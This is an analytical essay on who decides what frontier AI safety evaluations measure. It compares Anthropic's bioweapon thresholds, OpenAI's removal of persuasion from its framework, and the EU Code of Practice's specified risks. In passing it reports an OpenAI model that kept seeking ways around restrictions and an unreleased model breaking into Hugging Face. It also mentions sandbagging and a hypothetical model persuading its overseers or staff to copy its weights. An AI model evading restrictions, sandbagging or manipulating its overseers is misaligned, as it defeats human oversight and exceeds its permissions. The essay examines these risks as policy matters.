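# Who Should Decide What a Frontier AI Evaluation Suite Measures

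## How the content of an evaluation suite gets chosen

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Before a company releases one, its staff, and often some outsiders, test it. They ask it questions about virology, have it attack practice computer systems, and try to persuade it to help with crimes. An evaluation suite is the full set of tests that people run on a model to inform a decision, such as whether to release it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses the term more loosely in its engineering guidance, for any collection of tasks that measures particular capabilities or behaviours. Its example is a customer-support suite that tests refunds, cancellations and escalations. Even for that suite, someone had to choose those three things, rather than politeness or speed, to represent good customer support. Such choices determine the evaluation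 content, which consists of the risk categories a suite covers, the tasks within each category, and the weight each one gets.

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) lists three decisions that safety tests inform: whether a model is ready to deploy, which safeguards ship with it, and what the next round of safety training and research should focus on. When the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on a set of tests someone built. Test results can also delay a release. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (August 2026) that OpenAI was slowing the release of its model Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. A company that never tested for those capabilities would have had much less reason to wait.

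No evaluation suite can test everything. In *Safety by Measurement*, a review of evaluation methods, Grey and Segerie (2025) point out that a test can confirm that a model has a capability, but no test can prove that the model lacks it. There are also too many combinations of conditions to test, since just ten harms, ten kinds of user, ten languages and ten sets of software tools make ten thousand. Some dangers appear only when a model has two abilities together, such as recognising a test and hiding what it can do.

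Time runs short as well. The UK government's testing body, the AI Security Institute, in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, puts automated tests at a few days and the most intensive human testing at several weeks, often with a release date close by. Evaluators therefore leave most of the available tests on the shelf. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *HELM Safety*, cite a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which developers and testers had used only 12 on leading models by March 2024. (A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, for comparing models.)

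### Four choices inside one suite

Choosing what an evaluation suite measures involves four decisions: which risk categories to include, which tasks represent each category, how much effort each gets, and what result triggers action. Different people can make these decisions, and a suite can be sound on one and weak on another. Help with biological weapons is a useful example because Anthropic has published its reasoning for all four.

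The company first chooses which categories of risk to cover. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covers "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks". It lists four: known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, sabotage by AI models that have access to important systems, and automated research. Anthropic still considers other harms important, but addresses them through its usage policy and other research. It selects a risk on the basis of a threat model, which is a stated account of who or what could cause a harm with a model, and by what steps. For sabotage, for example, Anthropic describes the threat, AI's role in it, the size of the possible harm, its likelihood, and the reasons for giving it priority.

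Anthropic uses two threat models for chemical and biological weapons. In CB-1, people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, get significant help from an AI model in making or obtaining a known kind of weapon and using it. In CB-2, a well-resourced team wants a new kind of weapon, and the question is whether the AI model could replace the world-leading specialist the team would otherwise have to recruit.

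Then someone has to turn these accounts into tasks. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the underlying question plainly in CSET's *AI Safety Evaluations*: does access to a model increase a malicious actor's chance of success? Evaluators cannot safely find out by trying, so they use proxies. In September 2026 Anthropic published a system card, the document that accompanies a model's release, for Claude Mythos 5.1 and its more restricted twin. For CB-1 it describes three sorts of automated test:

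- two long tasks on acquiring a pathogen from start to finish;
- a multiple-choice test of virology that includes images;
- a test of whether the model can design DNA fragments that slip past the screening done by DNA-synthesis companies.

For CB-2, the model designed RNA sequences to score well on an unexplained laboratory measurement and predicted which altered shells of a harmless virus would assemble properly. Neither task involves a weapon, but Anthropic calls each an early indicator, "necessary but insufficient", of a skill that a weapons programme would need. It also gave biologists, working with specialists in using AI models, 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Whoever picks the tasks judges how far success at them predicts success at the real work they stand in for.

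Effort is the least visible of the four choices. Automated tests are easy to repeat, and each model got eight attempts at the RNA task, with a two-hour limit on its use of tools. An uplift trial takes far more effort because it compares people who have the model with people who have, say, only web search. Anthropic may skip such trials for models that do not push the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change its assessment. The AI Security Institute plans its work in three tiers. Worrying or surprising results from automated tests lead to some manual work, and worrying results there lead to full expert probing and perhaps a human study. This is a reasonable way to ration experts, but it makes their work depend on the automated results, so they may never look for a danger that the automated tests miss. The institute lists such false negatives as an open question.

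The last choice is which result triggers action. Anthropic set cutoff scores for what it calls notable capability. On the two long virology tasks the cutoff was 0.80, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. On the multiple-choice test, human experts averaged 0.221 and the model scored 0.58. On DNA screening, even the lower of two concern levels required success on all ten pathogens, and the model succeeded on one. Anthropic concluded that the model may have crossed the CB-1 threshold and treated it as though it had, applying real-time filters, access controls and protection against theft of the model.

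Test scores were less decisive for CB-2. Mythos 5.1 passed the mark on the viral-shell task and the first of two marks on the RNA task, yet Anthropic decided that it had not crossed the threshold, largely because the people who probed it reported that it had few original ideas and poor strategic judgement. That decision may well be right. But a mark for "notable" performance evidently differs from a threshold for action, and the company uses its own judgement to decide whether a model that passes the first has crossed the second. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the same decision about the next model but complained that nobody outside the company could tell what higher score would have changed it. The AI Security Institute hopes eventually to define in advance which results count as crossing a threshold. Thresholds can also change. Anthropic's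 August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes to the company's policy.

### Five ways of choosing

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for collecting and combining specialists' judgements. The specialists identify the hard steps in causing a harm, and test designers build tasks around those steps. The *Issue Brief* on early best practices from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, recommends grounding every safety evaluation in such expertise and drawing on a range of views where the science is unsettled.

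In crowdsourced evaluations, large numbers of people write the questions or judge the answers. In Chatbot Arena, which Kaiyom and colleagues name among the most prominent tests of capability, users determine the content by writing their own prompts. They then compare models' answers and vote, and the votes determine the rankings.

A regulator can also name the risks that developers must assess. Anthropic keeps a separate compliance framework for such rules, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice.

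Evaluators can base tests on failures found through red-teaming, which means probing a model for problems that planned tests may have missed. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on types of evaluation, red-teaming is good at finding risks that evaluators can then measure more systematically, so a failure found by one tester can become a regular test.

Finally, a company can decide for itself what to measure, usually in a written policy that it can change. Anthropic's four catastrophic risks come from such a policy.

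Real suites mix these methods. In the weapons example, a company policy set the categories, outside organisations helped build several of the tests, and invited experts probed the model in their own ways. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes another mixture: fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial auditing, in which testers actively look for problems. Describing a suite as "expert-led" or "required by law" is therefore not very informative, because experts may have written the tasks after a company picked the categories, and a law may name a risk while the developer decides what score counts as alarming.

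### Coverage, capture and legitimacy

Three criteria help in comparing these arrangements. The first is coverage, the extent to which a suite tests for what matters once people use the model. A coverage gap is a harm or ability that matters in use but that no test in the suite measures. OpenAI found one in 2026, when it gave its own staff limited access to a model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model kept looking for ways around restrictions where earlier models had given up, and that the existing evaluations had not captured this behaviour. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on the incidents, strengthened its safeguards and then restored access.

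Capture means steering evaluation content towards the interests of those who are tested, who pay or who hold office. For example, a developer might hire outside testers and limit their contract to chemistry, where its model is weak, when the real worry is the model's skill at hacking. Even if the testers ran every test honestly, the suite would still serve the developer. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) find that developers can substantially influence the scope, timing and publication of assessments that draw on non-public information. The researchers want auditors to define their own metrics and criteria.

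A company can have the power to influence an evaluation without using it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of the August report for the nonprofit evaluator METR. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Readers know this because the reviewers disclosed the terms. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which announced employee-like access for a METR team, Anthropic accepts that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

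Legitimacy is a decision-maker's standing to decide for others, judged by who took part, how fair the procedure was and how good the results are. It fails when, for example, a dozen engineers decide that a suite will test a chatbot's knowledge of explosives but not how it talks to children, and parents and teachers have no say and no way to object. This can happen even if the engineers have no financial motive. Brundage and colleagues write more generally that people outside the companies bear the consequences of these systems and can do little to scrutinise or contest them. The AI Security Institute argues that third-party evaluators (testers other than the developer) often have legitimacy because they are independent, including in their choice of risks. Independence helps prevent capture by the developer but does less for participation, since an evaluator can be free of the company and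 still never consult the people its choices affect.

### Why a missing test is hard to notice

People can criticize a bad test once they see its results. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, proposes asking of any safety evaluation what it measured and what claims that supports. Picking Vientiane from a list of four cities as the capital of Laos shows less knowledge than naming it unprompted, and a critic can point this out as soon as the score appears. After getting results from its DNA-screening test, Anthropic examined how the automatic grader awarded points and found that it could reject workable designs and pass others that would not function. The company now plans to drop the test. Results can also show that a test is no longer useful. Axios quotes Anthropic's admission that its most concrete task-based evaluations no longer register gains in capability.

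When a test is missing, readers have no result to question. A system card describes the tests the developer chose to report, so a reader who finds nothing about some harm cannot tell whether the developer thought it minor, tested for it and left out the result, or never considered it. Kaiyom and colleagues made some absences visible by listing prominent models against five safety benchmarks in a table and marking where results were missing. This method cannot reveal a harm for which nobody has written a test. OpenAI discovered its gap because a few people were using the model under close watch and its misbehaviour was conspicuous. A harm that built up slowly across millions of private conversations would be much harder to notice.

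## A company chooses: OpenAI drops persuasion from its framework

In December 2023, OpenAI published a list of dangers it would test its models for, including persuasion, which it defined as a model's ability to change what people believe or do. Its new list, published in April 2025, omitted persuasion. Most gaps in evaluation coverage have no comparable public record. Here, a reader can compare the two lists, look up OpenAI's criteria for including a danger, and judge how well those criteria explain the omission.

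### The list of December 2023

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set out how the company would track catastrophic risks. It had four categories:

- cybersecurity;
- CBRN threats, meaning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones;
- persuasion;
- model autonomy, which included a model's ability to copy itself, acquire resources and do AI research without human direction.

OpenAI described these categories as an attempt at the minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision. Each category had four levels, from low to critical, and the company would release a model only if it scored medium or lower once safeguards were in place.

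OpenAI reasoned that strong persuasion usually takes a lot of human effort, such as a one-to-one conversation or a polished podcast, whereas a model could produce any content up to its own level of persuasiveness at almost no cost. It therefore defined the risk levels by comparison with human persuaders. A low-risk model was about as persuasive as a low-quality article, and a medium-risk model matched an op-ed from a reputable news source. A high-risk model would match a "country-wide change agent" and could dramatically affect elections. A critical-risk model could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest, which OpenAI thought would make it a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states and extracting secrets.

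The company also sketched some tests, with placeholders for the results. In one, people would read political articles by a model or by human writers, and testers would compare how far each shifted their beliefs. Another would do the same through long conversations with a digital "friend". Other tests extended the category beyond politics to deception and social engineering. They would check whether employees gave their login details to a phishing site after an email from the model, whether a biology laboratory approved subtly dangerous research proposals, and whether the model could talk staff into copying its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, elsewhere. One of OpenAI's two worked examples of the procedure was a model that reached the high level on persuasion. Staff would delay its release until safeguards brought the risk down to medium, and would protect it from theft by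 foreign disinformation groups.

OpenAI called the list "almost certainly not exhaustive". Its Preparedness team had a standing duty to look for "unknown unknowns", which had their own row in the sample scorecard.

### The list of April 2025

Under the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI commits to measure three areas of capability, called Tracked Categories, at each covered release. They are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. AI self-improvement means the ability to speed up AI research, including research that makes the system itself more capable.

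Persuasion is in neither the tracked tier nor the lower one, the Research Categories. The lower tier holds capabilities that could cause or contribute to severe harm but do not meet the conditions for tracking. OpenAI promises to develop threat models and better measurements for the five it lists: acting alone over long periods, sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on tests), autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological capabilities.

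A Tracked Category has to pass five tests, which OpenAI based partly on a framework from Meta. The risk must be:

- **plausible**: someone can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm;
- **measurable**: OpenAI can build or adopt evaluations that closely track the potential for that harm;
- **severe**: a plausible threat model in the area would produce severe harm;
- **net new**: nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of actor using the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI;
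- **instantaneous or irremediable**: people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure could remedy it.

OpenAI says its framework is for risks of severe harm, by which it means harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does economic damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars. It says persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", but does not name the criterion that persuasion fails.

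### Persuasion against the five tests

Persuasion passes the plausibility test fairly easily. In 2023, OpenAI itself described how persuasion could lead to disaster through elections and the extraction of secrets. A path to thousands of deaths involves more steps, such as a campaign that incites ethnic violence or turns people against a vaccine during an epidemic, but the test only requires that someone can identify such a path.

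Whether persuasion is a net new risk depends on how one describes the outcome. Governments ran propaganda campaigns long before 2021, but the test covers scale, cost and actor, and a small group that could hold a million tailored conversations for very little money would be new. OpenAI's earlier point about cheap persuasion is in effect an argument that persuasion counts as net new. A model at the old critical level would create a net new risk however one describes the outcome, since no human persuader can convince almost anyone of almost anything.

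Severity is harder, because OpenAI measures it in deaths, grave injuries and dollars, and an election won by manipulation might not cause a countable amount of any of these, even if most people regarded it as a disaster. But this measure can't fully explain why OpenAI dropped persuasion, because the 2023 framework included persuasion under nearly the same threshold (hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or severe harm or death for "many individuals"). The newer threshold of "thousands" is more definite than "many", but a weapon for controlling nation-states would presumably meet either.

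The clearest obstacle to including persuasion is the requirement that a harm be instantaneous or irremediable. Influence campaigns usually take weeks or months, during which opponents can rebut them and the company can ban the accounts responsible. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz found this to be the only technical ground in the rules for leaving persuasion out. He accepts the purpose of the test, since a harm that people can deal with after it starts may not belong on a list of the worst ones. But he objects that persuasion can prevent its own remedy, because the people it has persuaded will not want to undo it. A model at the critical level could presumably also convince its overseers that it was below that level.

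OpenAI reads the same test more loosely for AI self-improvement. It tracks that risk because it is plausible, net new and "potentially irremediable". It worries about a rapid acceleration that would be hard to follow and whose consequences would be hard to predict. Nobody would feel that harm at once, and "potentially" is a weaker condition than the one on the list. Persuasion at the critical level would also pass if the test were read this loosely. The people who apply the five tests therefore decide how strictly to read each one.

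Failing a test also doesn't explain why persuasion is missing from the Research Categories, which are for capabilities that fail one. To qualify, a capability only needs the potential to cause or contribute to severe harm. OpenAI either thought persuasion lacked that potential or thought other parts of the company were handling it adequately. Its published reasons mostly suggest the second explanation.

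### Dangers without a test

Persuasion is a borderline case on the remaining test, whether a risk is measurable. Researchers can measure whether a message changes opinions. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) mentions work at Cornell and MIT in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories. But changing someone's answer in a study is far from changing an election, and OpenAI wants evaluations that closely track the potential for severe harm. An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, speaking anonymously to Goldman and Kahn, defended the company on the ground that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and is a more amorphous risk than help with weapons or hacking. Yet OpenAI had been assessing its models for persuasion before release when it announced in April 2025 that it would stop.

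More generally, the measurable test can exclude a danger of any size because nobody has built a way to measure it. The wording is fairly permissive, since it requires only that OpenAI *can* construct an evaluation. But OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), describes the Tracked Categories as established areas with "mature evaluations". Mature evaluations take money and time, and the company decides which ones to pay for. A danger it neglects stays unmeasured, which then counts against adding it to the list of dangers to measure.

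The test is reasonable in one respect, because a threshold that no evaluation can detect will never trigger a safeguard, and listing the danger anyway might lead the public to believe that someone is checking for it. The Research Categories also reduce the problem, because OpenAI created them partly for capabilities that need more study before anyone can measure them rigorously. For autonomous replication, it names promotion to a Tracked Category as the potential response. If the trouble with persuasion was measuring it, the obvious choice was to make it a Research Category.

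Mowshowitz also complains that version 2 no longer mentions unknown unknowns. The old scorecard had a row that treated unidentified dangers as a risk in their own right, whereas OpenAI now revises the framework once a new danger becomes known. OpenAI's later experience gives him some support, since its existing evaluations failed to detect that the long-running model kept looking for ways around restrictions.

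### Who proposes, approves and oversees the list

In 2023 the Preparedness team was mainly responsible for proposing changes, although other teams could also propose them. OpenAI told the team to use a monthly report to make the case for any new category as it emerged, including the evidence for and against. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of staff from across the company, assessed each case. OpenAI's leadership then decided, and the board could reverse the decision.

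Version 2 keeps most of this chain, but OpenAI no longer assigns any one team the standing task of proposing new categories. The Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or his designee decides. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and require reports, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI's leadership appoints the advisory group's members and chair for one-year terms and can decide without the group, which OpenAI says cannot "filibuster". Academics, independent experts, industry bodies and the US government may give feedback where the company considers it appropriate, but none has a vote.

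According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains.

Everyone with a formal say over the list therefore either works for OpenAI or sits on its board. The company sells a chatbot to the public, and it decided by itself to stop testing how persuasive that chatbot is. Capture could easily happen in this setting, but nothing published shows that commercial interest drove the change. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, voiced only a suspicion when he told Goldman and Kahn that one has to wonder whether OpenAI is simply chasing revenue.

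### OpenAI's reasons and its critics

OpenAI mainly argues that it deals with persuasion by other means. Its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, forbids using them to manipulate political views. The company also restricts political campaigning and lobbying with its tools, investigates influence operations, and studies how its models affect users' emotional well-being. It adds in the 2025 framework that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. It gives as examples its seat on the steering committee of C2PA, which sets technical standards for recording where a piece of media came from, and its support for state bills on the same subject in Florida and California.

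This argument has some merit, because the harm done by a persuasive paragraph depends on who sends it, to whom and how many times, and a company can learn that from its logs but not from a test before release. However, OpenAI also proposes to monitor use for signs of biological misuse, and it still tests for that risk before release. To decide whether to release a model, the company needs to know what people could do with it. Tests can show this, while monitoring only shows what people are already doing. Records of a video's origin will not help much either when the persuasion happens in a conversation with a chatbot and the user knows it is one.

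The change also removed a possible obstacle to release. Under the 2023 rules, OpenAI could not launch a model that scored high on persuasion until safeguards lowered the score. The framework has not included a persuasion score since April 2025.

Several of the people Goldman and Kahn interviewed objected. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at Brookings and two other institutes, said the decision ignored context, because persuasion may be extremely dangerous for children, people who know little about AI and people living under authoritarian governments. Etzioni called the downgrade a mistake, given how persuasive language models were becoming. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology was glad that companies publish their thinking at all, but thought it would be a troubling trend if they gave risks a lower priority just as their models came closer to posing them. Shyam Krishna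 of RAND Europe was more neutral and suggested that persuasion might now become a matter for regulators or for OpenAI's usage rules. Goldman and Kahn quote no reply from OpenAI. Radsch's point seems the strongest, because a harm that falls on many vulnerable people, a little at a time, may never reach the severity bar of thousands of deaths.

### Manipulation returns in 2026

OpenAI came closest to replying a year later, when it published its Frontier Governance Framework for regulators on 28 May (OpenAI, 2026). The document explains how OpenAI complies with new laws, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice, whose safety chapter requires signatories to assess harmful manipulation. OpenAI said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its own approach.

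OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers cyber offence, CBRN, loss of control and harmful manipulation, which it defines as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, including influence operations and election interference. Its threshold for severity is much lower than the Preparedness Framework's and is met by any material contribution to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident.

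For three of the four risks, OpenAI describes three tiers of capability and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, but it sets no tiers for manipulation, the fourth. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory", says it is at an early stage of working out how to assess the risk, and argues that monitoring after release may deal with it better than evaluation before. OpenAI promises to test models before release to find out whether they have reached a new tier. Without tiers, that promise does not commit the company to any particular test of manipulation. It may still run one, but OpenAI does not say in the framework what the test would measure or what score would cause concern.

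| Category in 2023 | Preparedness Framework, 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Tracked | Three tiers |
| CBRN | Biological and chemical tracked; nuclear and radiological in research | Three tiers |
| Model autonomy | Self-improvement tracked; long-range autonomy and replication in research | Three tiers under "loss of control", mostly exploratory |
| Persuasion | In neither tier | Named as "harmful manipulation", no tiers |

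OpenAI lets more people propose changes to the regulatory document than to the older framework's list. They are the Safety Advisory Group, the heads of Safety Systems and of Preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel and the executive leadership. The legal department runs the process and decides which updates the company needs. Everyone involved is still an insider, but they now have to meet a requirement written outside the company.

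On 18 August, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. The rewrite follows alarm over Astra's cyber capabilities and an incident in which another unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The same day, OpenAI promised a broader approach that extends beyond the current framework in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The changes it describes there concern monitoring, alignment and security, with no mention of persuasion.

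OpenAI had apparently not released the new version by late autumn. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* applied the existing critical threshold to the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November, still sorts its results into the same three Tracked Categories.

### What other companies leave out

OpenAI announced that it was dropping persuasion, but developers can also leave a subject out without saying so. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) looked for such omissions across the industry. It checked 186 reports that developers published when releasing a model, and 248 sources that appeared after release, most of them by outsiders, for seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups of people, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of the people who label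 data and moderate content.

Each report got a score from 0 to 3 on each subject. A 0 means it reported no evaluation, a 1 means it mentioned the subject vaguely, a 2 means it gave a concrete result with little explanation, and a 3 means it explained the evaluation well enough for a reader to understand what the evaluators had done. First-party evaluations, those by a model's own developer, averaged 0.77, while third-party evaluations averaged 2.64.

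These averages call for caution. Reuel and colleagues also report that academic developers scored best at release, averaging 0.77, while industry averaged 0.56, so the average for release reports alone must be below 0.77. The method probably also explains part of the gap between developers and outsiders. The researchers found third-party work by searching for evaluations of each subject, and an academic paper about bias, for example, will naturally cover bias in detail. A company's release report entered the sample even if it covered none of the subjects.

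The scores of individual companies are more informative, because they show how much the choice of subject varies among developers with plenty of resources.

| Subject in release reports | Anthropic | Google | Meta | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 1.22 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.47 |
| Sensitive content | 1.33 | 2.0 | 1.75 | 1.29 |
| Unequal performance | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.75 | 1.18 |
| Environment | 0.0 | 1.13 | 2.75 | 0.29 |
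| Privacy | 0.11 | 1.27 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| Financial cost | 0.22 | 0.67 | 1.0 | 0.24 |
| Labour | 0.0 | 0.67 | 0.0 | 0.24 |

Labour conditions have the worst coverage. Only 8.06% of first-party reports addressed them, which would be 15 of the 186. Outsiders could rarely fill the gap because they cannot see whom a company employs or on what terms.

The average score for environmental reporting fell from 2.25 for the four models in the sample released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for the eleven released in the third quarter of 2025. A lack of methods cannot explain the fall, since some developers had already reported on energy and emissions in detail. Meta's reporting on bias also declined. It was strong for the early Llama models but had shrunk to vague mentions by the latest release in the sample.

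To find out why, Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people from for-profit and non-profit developers in September 2025. One said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same person said that bias was not a priority and that, in the current political climate, "it's something we downplay". Another called the environment a touchy subject that companies preferred not to report on. Sensitive content got the most consistent attention. One interviewee attributed this to companies' fear for their reputations, since corporate risk management already covers toxic output. Others said they had no good methods for most of the subjects, or too few staff to do the work.

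The ten interviews show that a subject can disappear because it is hard to measure or because it is awkward. They are too few to show how common each motive is, and few participants came from outside Europe and North America. A subject's history can help a reader tell which motive applies. If a company used to report on the subject in detail and then stopped, difficulty is the less likely explanation. OpenAI's decision on persuasion therefore looks more like a change of priorities than a technical failure, although its earlier tests may well have been poor measures of real harm.

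The study measures how much developers disclose, so a high score does not prove that a test is sound, and a company may have run tests that it never reported. Reuel and colleagues also left out evaluations of dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons. The low scores for Anthropic and OpenAI therefore cover only part of what these companies test, arguably the part given the least weight in their safety policies.

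### The case for letting the company choose

A company can test versions of a model that outsiders seldom see. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI evaluates its models at their highest settings, with the best available tools and with refusals almost entirely removed, to find out what a determined attacker could get from them. It can also test a model partway through training, or an agent it uses only internally. Even Reuel and colleagues, who want stronger outside evaluation, accept that only developers can report authoritatively on their own costs, infrastructure, data sources and moderation labour.

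Insiders may also recognise a danger before anyone else does. OpenAI defines the high level of AI self-improvement as an effect equal to giving each of its researchers a capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. An outside committee could have proposed such a category, but it would have struggled to set the threshold without knowing how OpenAI's researchers work. OpenAI also chose to put persuasion on its 2023 list before any regulator required it, and Mowshowitz praised the company for including something that other companies' frameworks lacked.

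A company can also act quickly. When OpenAI concluded one night in August 2026 that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, it told the public the next day. In its August post on pacing, OpenAI says it then extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools and held back research until the work could meet stricter security standards. It could do this because it already had a category, a threshold and tests for cyber capabilities. A legislature or a standards body would have needed months to agree on any of these.

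These advantages are better reasons to give the company a large part in choosing what to measure than to give it the final say. Knowing its model helps a company identify dangers and design tests for them. That knowledge helps much less in deciding whether a manipulated election is as bad as a billion-dollar cyberattack, which depends on what matters to the people affected. The company can also drop a category as quickly as it can add one, and OpenAI's persuasion category lasted only sixteen months.

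## A regulator chooses: the EU's four specified risks

Three months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own framework, the EU published a list of dangers that included it. The list is part of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which gives companies one way to comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that signs its safety chapter must assess its most capable models for four "specified systemic risks". The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) defines them as follows:

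- **CBRN**: enabling chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents;
- **loss of control**: people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- **cyber offence**: enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure;
- **harmful manipulation**: enabling the strategic distortion of what people believe or do, by targeting large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions.

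### From the Act to a test

The AI Act came into force in August 2024. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those that pose a systemic risk. Such a risk must be specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread widely through the products built on a model. The impact can come from the model's reach or from harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model has capabilities this advanced if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

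Article 55 of the Act requires the developers of these models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. It doesn't specify which risks to test for. The Code lists the four specified risks and sets out a procedure for finding others.

To assess the risk of harmful manipulation, a company first writes scenarios, one of which might describe a campaign that holds thousands of tailored conversations with voters before an election. It gathers background information, such as research on persuasion, records of past incidents or interviews with people the model might affect. It then evaluates the model. It can choose among question sets, benchmarks, red-teaming, simulations and studies of how much the model helps people, but it must include some open-ended testing for surprises. Its testers must be at least as good at drawing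 out the model's abilities as the attackers in the scenario would be. Finally, the company estimates the probability and severity of the harm, compares the result with its own criteria, allows a safety margin, and proceeds only if it judges the risk acceptable.

The company must also search for risks beyond the four. It lists candidate risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, and society as a whole. The Code gives examples, including discrimination, loss of privacy, damage to mental health, concentration of power and child sexual abuse material. The company then decides which candidates are systemic risks, and those need scenarios and evaluations too.

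The EU chose four risk categories but left the choice of evaluation tasks to each company. The chapter doesn't require any particular benchmark or specify what score should cause alarm. The Code does set some minimum standards for effort. For example, it gives 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations, and it generally requires independent outside evaluators to test the model as well.

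The Code sets stricter rules on thresholds for the four specified risks than for any others. For each of the four, a company must define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It can use other criteria only for risks outside the four. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework sets no tiers for manipulation, which is hard to reconcile with this rule. OpenAI may have given regulators a fuller version, since the Code lets companies publish just a summary.

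Companies report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Each report must include all relevant test results, at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation, and a description of how the company searched for other risks. Officials can therefore question a company's decision to leave something out, which is difficult for someone who has only the system card.

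### Who wrote the list

Nearly 1,000 participants from industry, universities and civil society took part in drafting the Code. Thirteen chairs and vice-chairs wrote it, and nine of them are named on the safety chapter. The nine include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake, and Anka Reuel, who later led the study of which social impacts developers leave out of their reports. According to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the AI Office selected the chairs for their expertise and independence, which included having no financial interests, and to balance gender and geography.

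The other participants could comment, but the chairs decided what to change. They received 427 submissions before the first draft, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. AI companies also had their own workshops with the chairs. The published description of the process does not mention similar workshops for civil society groups. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) says the drafters had little time between receiving comments and publishing the new version, and warns that some passages might be unchanged because the drafters had not got to them.

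### How six risks became four

| Version | Risks every signatory had to assess | Other risks |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyber offence; CBRN; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Companies may identify more |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Cyber offence; CBRN; loss of human oversight; harmful manipulation; illegal discrimination | Companies commit to considering more |
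| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyber offence; CBRN; loss of control; harmful manipulation | Companies may consider more, including discrimination |
| Final text, July 2025 | The same four | Companies must search for more |

The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) treated automated AI research as a risk of its own, because it could speed up AI development in unpredictable ways. The second draft moved it under loss of human oversight. In the final text, a model that creates or improves AI systems by itself is one of several possible sources of loss of control. A company could therefore assess loss of control thoroughly and still give little attention to automated research, which OpenAI tracks as a separate category.

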